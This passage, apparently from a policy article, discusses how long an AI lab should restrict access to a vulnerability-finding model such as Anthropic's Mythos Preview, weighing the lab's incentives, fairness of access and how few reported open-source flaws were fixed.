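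A lab's own interests could make the window too short or too long. Landolt and colleagues expect a lab to choose too short a window, because it bears the burden of the delay while others get much of the protection. Commey thinks a lab may restrict access for too long, because control protects its subscription income and makes users depend on the lab. Anthropic had a reason to keep Mythos Preview restricted, since its partners would eventually pay high prices for it, and a reason to release it sooner, since it couldn't meanwhile sell the model to the hundreds of millions of people who use its other products.

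Anthropic has made access fairer over time. Open-source maintainers could apply from the start, and the August expansion included $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Independent researchers have been able to apply for verified access to Mythos models since October, but that was six months later than Apple and Microsoft got access.

Commey suggests tying a defenders' window to results, such as tested patches and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise ship them. Large partners would then have a reason to help smaller ones, because their own early access would count for less if others stayed unprotected. But when Anthropic counted in May, maintainers had fixed only 14% of the reported open-source flaws. If a lab waited for most of the rest to be fixed, another company could easily release a similar model first.
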